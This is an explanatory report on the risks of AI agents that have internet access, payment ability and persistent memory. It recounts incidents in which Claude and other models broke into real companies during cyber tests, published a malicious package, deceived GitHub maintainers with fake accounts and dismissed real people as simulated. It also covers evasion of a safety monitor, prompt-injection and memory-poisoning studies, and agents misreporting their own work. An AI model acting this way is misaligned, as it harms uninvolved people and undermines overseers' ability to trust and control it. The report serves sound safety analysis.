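Anthropic merged about 2,500 code changes a day in May 2026 and more than 30,000 a day as of September, according to its *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (2026). The second number may be closer to a record than an average. A chart reproduced in Willison's *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (2026) peaks at 30,401 on September 9, after about 17,000 a day earlier that month. At ten minutes per change, reviewing 2,500 changes would take about 52 people a full eight-hour day, and reviewing 30,000 would take 625 people. Anthropic has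 built AI-assisted review tools, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Reinvents Source Control As Claude Floods the World With Code* (2026). Such tools can read far more code than people can, but they might miss the same problems as the model that wrote the code.

Vibe coding appeals to people partly because it doesn't require an engineer, so many users of coding agents now won't know that they need a staging system or a remote backup. Replit's automatic separation of databases protects these users even if they have never heard of the problem.

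Backups and version control can restore only what their owner controls. If Replit's agent had emailed all 1,206 executives instead of deleting their records, a rollback could not have recalled the messages.

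## Internet access

An agent needs internet access to email 1,206 executives. Developers usually grant this access for modest purposes, such as looking up documentation or downloading a software package. But the same access often lets the agent publish files, open accounts and write to strangers. Its operators don't control the machines and inboxes that receive what it sends.

### Reading and writing

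An agent reads from the internet when it fetches pages, files or packages. This changes almost nothing outside the agent's own machine, but it affects what the agent does next. The agent may find the answer to a problem it was supposed to solve itself, as often happened in OpenAI's training runs. It may also read text that someone wrote to mislead it.

An agent writes when it changes something on someone else's machine, for example by posting a comment, uploading a package, registering an account or sending a message. It might be able to delete a post later, but not the copies that other people have already downloaded.

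Operators sometimes think of internet access as read-only when nothing enforces that. Even fetching a page involves sending a request to a server. Web standards distinguish requests that fetch from requests that submit, but a connection normally carries both unless someone installs a filter that can tell them apart. Such a filter can still miss cases, because some sites act on an ordinary fetch. For example, opening the link in a confirmation email may be enough to cancel a booking.

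An agent restricted to a list of approved sites may still be able to publish material online. Coding agents often need GitHub, where developers share code, and PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. Both sites accept contributions from the public. Even if the operator gives the agent no account on them, the agent may be able to register one.

In July 2026, agents at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, used their internet access to act against real people. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), it had given them this access so that they could download tools, and didn't anticipate that they would use it this way.

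A stricter arrangement gives the agent no outside connection and keeps copies of the packages it needs on a server inside the sandbox. But that server may need its own connection to fetch new packages, and OpenAI's models used such a connection to reach the internet in July 2026.

### Prompt injection

Text on a web page can change what an agent does after reading it. A language model receives the operator's instructions, the user's request and whatever the agent has just fetched as a single text. Developers mark the different parts and train the model to give priority to the operator and the user, but the training doesn't guarantee that it will. Anyone who can put text where an agent will read it can therefore try to give the agent instructions, an attack known as prompt injection.

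Suppose a user asks an agent to compare hotel prices. One hotel has hidden an instruction on its page, in white text on a white background, for AI assistants to recommend that hotel and forward the user's latest booking confirmation to an email address. If the agent can only read pages and write a summary, the worst result is a bad recommendation. If it can also read the user's email and send messages, a stranger may learn the user's name and travel dates.

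In the earlier formula, prompt injection raises g, the share of outputs that mislead. It can raise g for every agent that reads the same page, so the resulting failures may happen together.

In August 2025, Anthropic began a trial of Claude for Chrome, an agent that operates a web browser, and reported on 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the company's new defenses and 11.2% with them. Before Anthropic added the defenses, an email posing as a security notice got the agent to delete the user's messages without asking.

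These figures are more than a year old, and models and defenses have changed since. They also measure deliberate attacks, which most web pages don't contain. But an attacker can post the same text where thousands of agents will read it, and at a success rate of 11.2%, it would redirect 112 of every 1,000 agents that read it.

### Three break-ins during Anthropic's tests

In a capture-the-flag exercise, testers hide a secret, called the flag, on a machine in a practice network and ask a model to break in and retrieve it. AI companies use these exercises to measure how well a model could carry out a cyberattack. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident on July 21, 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests to find models that had reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three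 incidents, across six of those runs, in which a Claude model broke into the real systems of an outside organization.

All six runs used test environments from Irregular, an outside evaluation company. Anthropic had told the models in the prompt that they were in a simulation and had no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The prompts set no limits on where to look for the flag, and the models ran without the filters that block cyberattacks in Anthropic's released products. Nobody had meant to grant internet access, so it was an acquired affordance, but the models didn't have to break out of anything to get it.

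In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 was attacking a made-up company that shared its name with a real one. When it couldn't get the flag from the practice target, it found the real company's website and attacked that instead. It extracted credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. A fuller assessment by Anthropic (2026), published in September, describes the most aggressive of these runs, in which the model downloaded all the users' email addresses, pulled chat histories and deleted an account. OpenAI disclosed a similar case in early August, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). In that case too, Irregular had mistakenly left models with internet access, and they broke into a real website with the same name as a fictional company.

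Claude Mythos 5 found the fictional company's setup instructions for new developers, which included installing a Python package. No package of that name existed on PyPI, so the model decided to publish a malicious one and wait for its target to install it. It succeeded after more than a thousand actions, including a failed attempt to pay for a phone number.

PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already downloaded and run it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them for malware. One company's scanner leaked credentials that the model used to get into the company's live database. The model had no information about this company when it uploaded the package. It was attacking one fictional target, but anyone could download the package from the public registry.

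The remaining incident involved an internal research model. The test environment automatically shut down the model's target machine after 24 hours. The model then scanned roughly 9,000 targets on the internet for alternatives and broke into one company's application. Scanning is close to reading, since a probe may only identify what a machine is running, but here it led the model to a real company's system.

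In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident among transcripts that its first search had missed. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but the command to do so didn't work because of a fault in Anthropic's harness. The model tried to give up seven more times, and between attempts it broke into a third party's machine and read one person's private information. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious as these four.

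Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. That ratio depends heavily on how often someone left an internet connection open. Most of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests have no connection, so the ratio doesn't measure how likely a model with internet access is to attack somebody. Anthropic had reached two of the three organizations in the July disclosure, and neither had noticed the activity.

### When the targets began to look real

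In its July account, Anthropic reported signs that newer models behaved better. Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three, recognized that it was attacking a real company and continued. Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet but then reasoned that it was not. The research model, the newest, concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic warned against drawing firm conclusions from three incidents, and its later experiments supported that caution.

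In those experiments, researchers restarted each model from chosen points in its transcript, sometimes after editing the evidence it could see, and recorded what it did next.

Whether it had permission seems to have affected Opus 4.7's actions more than whether the company was real. When the researchers interrupted it with questions, its answers described the company as real 89% of the time and its own access to the system as authorized 75% of the time. It acted against the real site in about 69% of unmodified replays, and adding a record of the company's years-old web domain barely changed that rate. A banner stating that access wasn't permitted cut the rate to about 23%, and nearly all of the remaining actions were reads. A direct prohibition from the operator cut the rate to zero.

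**Mythos 5** was much harder to stop with evidence. During the original run, it wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then decided the internet was simulated, partly because the computer's clock showed the year as 2026. When the researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence by itself, the copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems. In the original run, the model clearly acknowledged such evidence in only about 1% of its actions.

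Stronger evidence that the target was real changed what Mythos 5 wrote more than what it did. Adding signs of a real system just as it was about to commit to the package plan raised the share of replays in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. It still went outside its sandbox in about 45% of replays, roughly as often as before. A flat statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route, but in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated place to upload it instead.

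The research model may have stopped partly by luck. When the researchers restarted it from the point where it had recognized the real company, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. But it always quit within four turns of discovering that its target was gone when its instructions allowed it to end a broken task without penalty.

Anthropic also built a simulated capture-the-flag test with no solution inside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious package or deceiving a person, in 82% of runs. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33% of runs. But Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which are older than all three, did so in 21% and 22%. Mythos 5 looks like an outlier on this test, and the other results don't show steady improvement from one generation to the next.

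### The UK AI Security Institute's test

AISI's incident occurred during a comparison of two practice networks. AISI ran seven models on them, 122 times in total, with internet access deliberately switched on and the developers' cyber filters switched off. Between July 25 and 28, 2026, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

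Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* that nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (about 21%) affected real people or organizations. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was one run in 35 (3%). These rates better reflect what a connected model does than Anthropic's one in 23,500, but only for a hard hacking task with the filters off.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 searched GitHub for software that it thought a machine in the test was using. It chose a project whose developers had nothing to do with the test, submitted a change containing malicious code, and tried to get the change approved. Willison (2026), a programmer who quotes AISI's technical report at length, describes emails to both maintainers under invented names and a bug report with hidden instructions for any coding agent that might read it.

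Another GitHub user publicly warned that the change contained malware. The agent denied it and used a second account to post a supposedly independent review. It planned to delay the review by a few minutes so the accounts wouldn't look coordinated. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* adds that the agent replaced the malicious code with a new variant while claiming to have fixed an accident. A maintainer refused to approve the code.

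A suspicious member of the public ran the code in an isolated environment, which the agent could briefly access. The agent also left public messages and accounts that later agents found and reused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but said that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

Like a chat assistant's answer, the malicious change could do little until somebody accepted it, and a careful reader stopped it. The package on PyPI didn't need a reader, because the scanners installed it automatically. Internet access can therefore remove the person between an output and its effect, or it can put a stranger there who never agreed to check an AI system's work and may not know that a machine wrote it.

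On the morning of July 28, three days after the unsanctioned activity started, AISI's general security monitoring detected traffic leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. Nobody had set up real-time monitoring of the evaluation.

### Operational failure or alignment failure

In July, Anthropic called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". An alignment failure is, roughly, one where the model's own tendencies make it act against what its developers want. One argument for Anthropic's initial reading is that the models could not have broken into any of these companies if the test environments had been offline as intended. Another is that the operators had given the models false information about where they were. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million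 transcripts to find four models* also attributes the problem to the supply chain for evaluations, since the same partner had built all the environments.

But a missing barrier doesn't explain why a model would delete a real user's account. By August 31, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described a failure of operational security and two alignment issues. The September assessment called these issues biased reasoning, meaning that a model interprets evidence in ways that justify what it is doing, and recklessness, a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic also said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had said it believed. In October, it called Mythos 5's behavior in AISI's test "a serious failure of alignment".

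AISI had acknowledged from the start that its own choices partly enabled the behavior. It had opened the internet connection, turned off the filters and not told the agents to avoid social engineering (manipulating people into helping with an attack). An error in some prompts also led agents to believe that they could solve the challenge only by going outside its intended scope. But some agents went outside the scope even in runs where they had the instructions needed to solve the challenge properly. The faulty prompt therefore can't fully explain the behavior, though the other choices might, since they applied to every run.

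Outside experts were similarly divided. Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet and the missing filters. In *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Stokel-Walker, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks". Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, was more worried about the models. He pointed out that similar behavior had appeared at several developers, all of which have enormous financial incentives to prevent it.

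Mitchell is right that people set up these attacks, but the task was to break into a practice network, not to deceive an unrelated software maintainer. The internet connection let the models' output reach real companies, as the operational reading holds, and the alignment reading explains why that output was an attack on them. Cutting off internet access is the more dependable fix for a test, but an agent whose job is to work online needs that access, so the model's own tendencies matter more in ordinary products.

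A false belief about being in a test can remove one of the restraints on those tendencies. A model that would refuse to attack a real company may attack one it believes is fake. In Anthropic's simulated capture-the-flag runs, every severely harmful action came from a model that had called something about the situation fake. In 76% of the harmful runs with Mythos 5, the model seemed to treat the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24%, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but dismissed the people as bots or actors. According to iTnews, the agent in AISI's test similarly reasoned that GitHub was probably "genuinely real" but still treated the developers as part of the exercise.

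This evidence is limited, as Anthropic acknowledges, because the model was right that the situation was fake in the simulated runs. The belief that a situation is fake may also sometimes follow from the decision to attack. When researchers paused the Mythos 5 transcript soon after the model had committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged a possible real-world impact in up to about 88% of its answers. By action 250, that had fallen to about 15%, although the internet was still real. The model may have adopted the belief partly because it made continuing easier.

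Training could also contribute. Many training environments are simulations, and Anthropic suggests that its models may tend to assume they are in one when unsure. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model justified reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that the website or application was fake. It was correct in those cases, but the habit is dangerous in a model that can't reliably tell fake websites from real ones.

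A model's belief that its environment is simulated can also weaken outside checks. When Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. Without that reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%.

Anthropic has since asked outside evaluators to run cybersecurity tests without internet access by default and to confirm that each challenge can be solved. It also asked them to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims like "You do not have internet access". If somebody leaves a connection open by mistake, the instruction still applies, but the claim becomes false and gives the model a reason to doubt that what it sees is real.

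But instructions can become less effective during a long run. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when researchers reminded it of the task's scope immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. The original run lasted 1,881 actions.

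## Payment ability

Mythos 5 also tried to pay for a phone number during that run, although it had no money. It needed a PyPI account to publish its package, the account required an email address, and getting an email address seemed to require a phone number. According to Anthropic, the model looked for a free number and didn't find one, then tried several ways to get funds to buy one, all of which failed. It then found a free email provider that let it register, and used that address to open the account.

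The lack of money blocked one route but not another. A card with a $50 limit would have been more than enough to open the blocked route, since a phone number probably costs a few dollars. The limit would have protected the card's owner, but not the companies whose machines later ran the package.

### How a false claim becomes a transfer

Suppose a user asks for the cheapest hotel room near a station, and the agent picks one for $180 because it missed another for $140. If the agent can only chat, it writes "this is the cheapest option", and the user can compare prices before booking. If the agent can pay, the hotel already has the $180 by the time the user reads that sentence. The user still gets a room, so the loss is only $40 if the two rooms are equally good.

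A false delivery record can lead a company to pay the full price for goods it has not received. Suppose a company lets an agent pay suppliers once goods arrive, and scores it on how quickly it closes orders. The agent can raise its score by recording "the goods arrived" for 60 office chairs that have not arrived. This gamed output triggers payment for all 60 chairs. Accounts departments normally guard against this by comparing the order, the delivery record and the invoice before they pay. This check offers little protection if the agent wrote the delivery record, because the only evidence of delivery is then the agent's own claim.

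Undoing a payment requires someone else to act. A developer with a backup can restore a deleted database without help, but a payer needs the recipient to return the money, or a bank or court to take it back. The recipient may have done nothing wrong, as when a hotel offers a room at $180 and provides it.

### Five ways to pay

How much a bad purchase costs, and whom, depends on the payment method.

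| Method | Who authorizes | Who can refuse | Who can reverse | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card stored in a browser | The user, once, by saving the card | The merchant or the card's bank | The merchant by refund, or the bank after a dispute | The user, unless a refund or dispute moves the loss to the merchant or bank |
| Single-use token | The user, for one checkout | The merchant or the payment provider | As for the card behind it | As for the card, up to the token's maximum |
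| Signed mandate | The user, by signing an order or a set of limits | The merchant, the payment companies and the service holding the card | Depends on the payment method behind it | Depends on the payment network's rules |
| Company account | Whoever at the company gave the agent access | The bank, or an approver inside the company | The bank for card payments, usually only the recipient for completed transfers | Usually the company |
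| Cryptocurrency wallet | Whoever controls the wallet's key, which may be the agent | Usually nobody | Usually only the recipient, by sending the money back | The wallet's owner |

When an agent pays with a stored card, the merchant and the bank may not know that an agent is involved, and the credit limit may be the only cap on total spending. A bank can ask for extra confirmation, such as a code sent by text message, but an agent that can read the user's messages could enter the code itself.

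Single-use tokens let an agent pay without being given the card. Stripe, OpenAI and Meta use these tokens in the Agentic Commerce Protocol, an open standard they built for purchases by agents. Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* page lists the April 17, 2026 version as the latest, and SumUp's *Go SDK for the Agentic Commerce Protocol* (2026), a software toolkit published in August, still targets it as the stable version.

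The card details go to a payment provider, which returns a token that stands in for the card number. In the Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegate payment* specification, each token is limited to one merchant, one checkout session and a maximum amount, expires at a set time, and works only once. Eco, a payments vendor, says that the provider enforces these limits and that the agent never gets the card number. If a prompt injection got the agent to send its token to a stranger, the stranger could do little with it.

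Under the Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegated Payment Spec*, OpenAI is not the merchant of record (the business that legally makes the sale). The merchant remains responsible for refunds and for chargebacks, which happen when a cardholder disputes a payment and the bank takes it back from the merchant.

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is built around signed mandates, which also record what the user wanted. Google's *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* announced the protocol's transfer to that industry association for open standards, along with version 0.2, which added purchases made while the user is away. FIDO Alliance (2026) said in April that it would draw on AP2 and a Mastercard contribution to develop its own specifications.

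Suppose a user wants a pair of shoes once the price drops below $100. The agent drafts a mandate with that limit. A "trusted surface", a screen with no language model behind it, shows the draft to the user, who approves it. When the price drops, the agent assembles an order and signs a second mandate for exactly that order with its own key. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires the merchant to check the order against the user's limits, and the service that holds the card to check the payment. Both must use ordinary code for this and refuse if a check fails.

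AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that prompt injection can't be prevented and that any agent could be an attacker, and it relies on the limits to cap the worst-case damage.

But the merchant's software can check only limits written in a form it can test, such as "under $100". It can't check for "the cheapest option", because nobody in the sale knows every other shop's price. If the agent pays $95 for shoes that another shop sells for $60, the purchase still passes every check.

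A shopping agent could also reuse a mandate, for example by buying two pairs of shoes when the user authorized only one. The AP2 documentation makes the agent responsible for preventing this, even though it otherwise treats the agent as a potential attacker. The documentation suggests having ordinary code check each order before the agent's key signs it. Payment companies may reject a second overlapping order, but they don't have to.

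A mandate also does not settle who pays for the agent's mistakes. The documentation for version 0.1 of AP2 gives the example of an agent that picks blue shoes instead of red. If the user approved the final cart, the signed cart shows the blue shoes, which presumably hurts the user's case. If the agent bought them without that approval, the mismatch with the signed instructions supports the complaint. Each payment network still sets its own liability rules, and version 0.2 does not cover the details of dispute resolution. The user who overpaid for the $95 shoes would probably have no claim, since the purchase met every limit.

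### Card disputes and blockchain transfers

A blockchain is a record of transfers that many computers share. Banks and card companies can often reverse a payment, but a blockchain has no intermediary that can stop or reverse a transfer. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts*, argue that this makes an agent's mistakes and thefts unusually hard to undo. The paper also covers smart contracts, which are programs stored on a blockchain that can hold and pay out money. These usually can't be deleted, so a faulty or fraudulent contract may keep taking money from people even after someone shuts down the agent that created it.

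Two of the paper's cases involve ordinary transfers. An agent called Lobstar Wilde tried to tip someone $100 but sent tokens worth $450,000. Another agent, AIxbt, sent an attacker about $100,000 in cryptocurrency after the attacker injected a command. The first case looks like a mistake and the second like a hijacking, but the owner lost funds in both.

Marino and Juels acknowledge that blockchain transfers can sometimes be controlled. Exchanges that convert cryptocurrency into ordinary money can block customers, and the issuers of some stablecoins (tokens meant to hold a steady value) can freeze funds. Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, has rolled back its record at least once. The paper proposes several safeguards that build on controls like these, including spending limits, wallets that need a human's signature as well as the agent's, and reversible transfers. But a freeze helps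 only if somebody acts before the recipient moves the money.

Card disputes have limits too. The cardholder has to notice the problem in time and have a reason the bank accepts. A successful dispute often just moves the loss to the merchant, who may lose both the goods and the money if the goods have already shipped.

A cryptocurrency wallet can also be the safer choice if it holds very little. Suppose an agent makes $10,000 of bad card purchases and disputes recover 80%, leaving the user $2,000 worse off. An agent with a $500 wallet and no way to borrow or refill it loses at most $500, even if nobody recovers anything. The simplest protection for Lobstar Wilde's owner would have been to keep most of the $450,000 in a wallet that the agent couldn't use.

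A mandate can prove that the user authorized a payment, but whether anyone can undo the payment depends on how the money moved. AP2's documentation includes a sample purchase through x402, which Marino and Juels describe as a standard that lets websites charge agents in stablecoins.

### Caps on each purchase and caps on the total

Suppose an agent may spend up to $50 on each purchase and makes 200 purchases a day. If every purchase is bad, it can lose 200 × $50 = $10,000 a day. Adding a cumulative cap of $500 limits the total loss to $500, which the agent would reach after ten purchases at the full $50. If that cap resets every day, the agent can lose up to $15,000 over 30 days, compared with $300,000 under the per-purchase cap alone.

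The Agentic Commerce Protocol's tokens each have a maximum amount, but they have no field for a total across several tokens. Two hundred $50 tokens would each pass, so any daily limit has to be set elsewhere, such as on the card itself. AP2's *Payment Mandate* specification offers both kinds of cap, as well as lists of allowed merchants. A merchant list could have stopped a purchase like the phone number, which would have fit easily within either cap.

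A cumulative cap is harder to enforce than a $50 limit on each payment because the software needs a record of everything the agent has already spent under the same mandate. Farigate, a small vendor whose software checks AP2 mandates, records the budget as evidence but doesn't yet enforce it, according to its documentation. A user of such a product could sign a $500 budget and still lose $10,000 in a day, unless another party to the payment enforces the budget.

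Scheduled payments can also push an agent over its budget if nobody counts them before they are made. Dakota, another payments vendor, counts them against the budget for the period in which they fall due. Its documentation warns developers to read the overall cap as well as the cap for each recipient, because software that reads only the recipient caps could schedule payments well beyond the overall cap.

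A spending cap can also fail if two programs use different units. AP2's specification gives the per-payment maximum in cents but states no unit for the budget, which its example writes as 1000.00. If one program records a $500 budget in cents, as 50000, and another reads that number as dollars, the cap becomes $50,000.

A cap also has to cover the combined spending of all agents. If a company gives 20 agents a $500 budget each, it could again lose $10,000. None of these caps limits what an agent can promise to pay later, which caused trouble for an AI shopkeeper in Anthropic's office.

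### Project Vend

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a trial in which Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, ran a small automated shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month, with help from Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company. Claudius chose stock, set prices and talked to customers over Slack. Willison, in *Project Vend*, quotes its instructions, which told it to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0.

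The shop run by the AI agent Claudius lost money, and a chart reproduced by The Decoder shows its net worth falling between March 13 and April 17, 2025. Claudius quoted prices for tungsten cubes without finding out what they cost, and sold them at a loss. Futurism, citing the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus, reports that one sale of the cubes cut the shop's net worth by 17% in a day. Customers also talked Claudius into giving them discounts and free items.

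Anthropic reports that for a time Claudius told customers to send payments through the payment app Venmo to an account that it had made up. The customers would have been the ones sending money based on this false information. Claudius also passed up an easy profit. When someone offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online, it said only that it would keep the request in mind.

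In the second phase, which Anthropic reported in December 2025, Claudius ran on newer models and could always see what it had paid for each item. Anthropic also made it research prices and delivery times before giving a quote. The business expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Anthropic notes that staff had also grown tired of pressing Claudius for deals, which may explain part of the improvement.

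Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, an agent called Seymour Cash, partly to stop the giveaways. The number of discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of free items halved. But Cash tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, both of which gave up the revenue entirely. Someone who tracked only discounts would have seen a large improvement. Cash denied more than 100 requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. Cash and Claudius ran on the same underlying model, and Anthropic thinks they shared many blind spots.

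Claudius had no payment interface in this phase, so it had to check with a person before buying anything, but it could still make commitments. An engineer asked for a contract fixing the January price of a large amount of onions, and Cash proposed terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. If the market price was higher, the shop would pay the customer the difference. At $2 a pound, it would have owed 400 × $1.35 = $540 without buying any onions. Both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans onion futures.

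Anthropic then let reporters at The Wall Street Journal try to trick the system. OECD's *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials* (2025), an AI incident database entry with an AI-generated summary, puts the losses in offices and newsrooms at over $1,000. The sum is small, but the shops were small too, and the customers were looking for weaknesses.

Andon Labs has since given agents more direct control of money. Its founders put $100,000 in a bank account for Andon Market, a boutique in San Francisco, and gave the agent, Luna, a debit card. If the card can't overdraw the account, the balance limits what Luna can spend, though most people would choose a much lower limit for an experiment. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) reported that the store had been "limping along" since it opened on April 10.

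The company also runs cafés, again with no human decision-makers, according to Fortune (2026). *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of one where the agent ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. When the staff objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, until they told it that the eggs would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for the fresh sandwiches because fresh ones spoiled too quickly. These orders were probably too cheap to hit any sensible spending cap, and the café has no grounds to dispute a charge when the supplier delivers what the agent ordered.

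## Persistent memory

An agent that forgets the café has no stove could order 120 eggs again next week. Persistent memory lets it save the staff's correction and read it before the next order, but memory can also preserve a mistake. If the agent saves a note that the café needs 120 eggs a week, later orders may repeat the mistake, and each will look normal compared with the one before.

### What agents store and who can read it

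The simplest form of memory is a profile of the user, with facts such as a name, a time zone or a preference for aisle seats. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways of writing one. In ChatGPT, the model saves an entry by calling a memory tool. With add-on software such as Mem0, a separate program reads the conversation and selects what to save. ChatGPT-style systems then give the model every saved entry in each new conversation. Users can correct a profile if the product displays it and they think to look.

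A notes file gives the agent more freedom. OpenClaw, an open-source program for running a personal agent, keeps a file of long-term memories and a log for each day. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenClaw adds the long-term file to the model's input in private sessions but not in group chats. A default instruction tells the agent to read the logs for today and yesterday, and it can search for older entries. The agent can edit all of these files, including the one that holds its own operating instructions, so it can turn a passing remark into a standing instruction. The chat window doesn't show the files, so the owner has to open them on the machine where the agent runs.

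Some agents also keep a searchable store of past sessions. The office assistant in *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) handles email and a calendar. Depending on its design, it saves each interaction as a summary, a list of facts, a useful sequence of actions or the exact text. Such stores typically return the entries that most resemble the current request, so an entry can go unread for months and then reappear. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that many of these stores are databases that a person can't easily read without special queries or tools.

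Several agents may also read the same file, such as a team's project notes, when their tasks or their own notes point to it. Everyone with access can inspect a shared file, but anyone who can edit it can change what all the agents read. In Shapira and colleagues' study, a researcher who didn't own an agent persuaded it to save a link to a set of rules that the researcher could edit. After the researcher changed the rules, the agent tried to get other agents to shut down and removed people from a chat server. It also passed the link to another agent without being asked. An owner who checked only the agent's memory file would have missed the change to the rules, because the link stayed the same.

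### How a false note loses its context

If an agent saves a false statement to memory, the statement reappears in later sessions as background information, in the same form as the user's real preferences. In those sessions, the agent usually can't see the conversation or the failed command that produced it. Without memory, the statement ends with the session, apart from anything the user or agent has already done because of it.

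Agents also shorten their records when they approach the limit on how much text a model can read at once. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, warn that this can make a tool's error or an attacker's text permanent. They recommend tracking where each entry came from.

Shortening an agent's memory can keep a claim but lose the details around it, which might include the reason to doubt the claim. In *Can an LLM dream?* (2026), an agent rewrote its text memory every night under a size limit. The limit never removed a whole item, but in one version of the experiment it removed an average of 52 details over ten nights.

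An agent might have to migrate customer records from an old database to a new one. It starts comparing the two copies, the comparison stops halfway, and the agent records "migration verified". This could be an honest mistake, or a gamed output if someone scores the agent on finished jobs. In either case, the agent has only that note in its next session, and the note doesn't show that the comparison was incomplete.

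Count the session that wrote the note as the first of 30. Assume that every session relies on the note while it stands, and then has a 10% chance of correcting it before the session ends. The second session relies on it with probability 0.9, the third with probability 0.9^2, and so on:

expected sessions relying on the note = 1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + … + 0.9^29 = (1 − 0.9^30)/0.1 ≈ 9.6

Without memory, only the first session relies on the claim. The result with memory depends heavily on the invented 10% chance that each session corrects the note. If that chance were 50%, about two sessions would rely on the note, and if it were 1%, about 26 would. *What to Admit and How to Present* (2026) uses a benchmark relevant to the real rate, since one task tests whether a stored claim overrides evidence given to the model.

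The average also doesn't show when the harm happens. Suppose the agent is due to delete the old database in the tenth session to save money. The probability that the false note will still be there is 0.9^9, or about 39%. The note may have done no harm before the deletion, but correcting it afterwards can't bring back records that the agent never copied.

A false note in memory can raise g, the share of outputs that mislead in the earlier formula, even in sessions where the model reasons well, because the model starts from a false premise. The resulting errors also come in clusters, because sessions that rely on the same note aren't independent chances to get the answer right.

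In Shapira and colleagues' study, a researcher emailed a fictional password to an agent called Ash and then asked it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting a single email, so it reset its email setup. It reported that the secret was gone, but its owner could still see the message in the online mailbox. The next day, when the owner asked for a summary of the previous day, Ash published a post that included the line "Nuclear options work".

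*From Language to Action* (2026) gives the agent controlling a robot records of its earlier attempts, each labeled a success or failure by the agent's own judgment. The effect of these records on later success was inconclusive and varied between models and tasks. The paper suggests false labels as the reason but doesn't test that explanation separately.

Deleting a false note may not get rid of the error. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes a cycle called error reproduction, in which an agent stores a wrong lesson, acts on it, and later draws new lessons from the records of those actions. It may then arrive at the same wrong lesson, even if somebody has deleted the original. The paper's data show associations between earlier and later lessons that fit this account but don't prove it. After finding that the migration was never verified, a careful user would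 also check what the agent wrote in the sessions that relied on the note.

### Experiments with planted memories

An attacker can put a false memory into an agent. This is a form of prompt injection, but the harm may come long after the agent reads the attacker's text.

Pulipaka and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 700 pairs, each consisting of a document and a false memory. The simulated attacker controlled only the document, which a user asked the assistant to process. The false memory was about the assistant's opinions or manner in conversation in 500 pairs, and about actions with tools in the other 200. The researchers measured separately whether the assistant saved the memory, whether a later session retrieved it, and whether the assistant then acted on it. The table gives the range across the six models when the later request was related to the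 planted memory.

| Stage | Conversation | Actions with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant saves the false memory | 64–99.8% | 6.5–97% |
| Later session retrieves it, once saved | 90–95% | 94–98% |
| Assistant acts on it, once retrieved | 42–85% | 60–89% |
| All three happen | 41–74% | 3–66% |

For unrelated requests, all three happened at most 5% of the time. A planted memory is therefore likely to go unnoticed until the user raises its subject, and a quick test on other topics would probably miss it.

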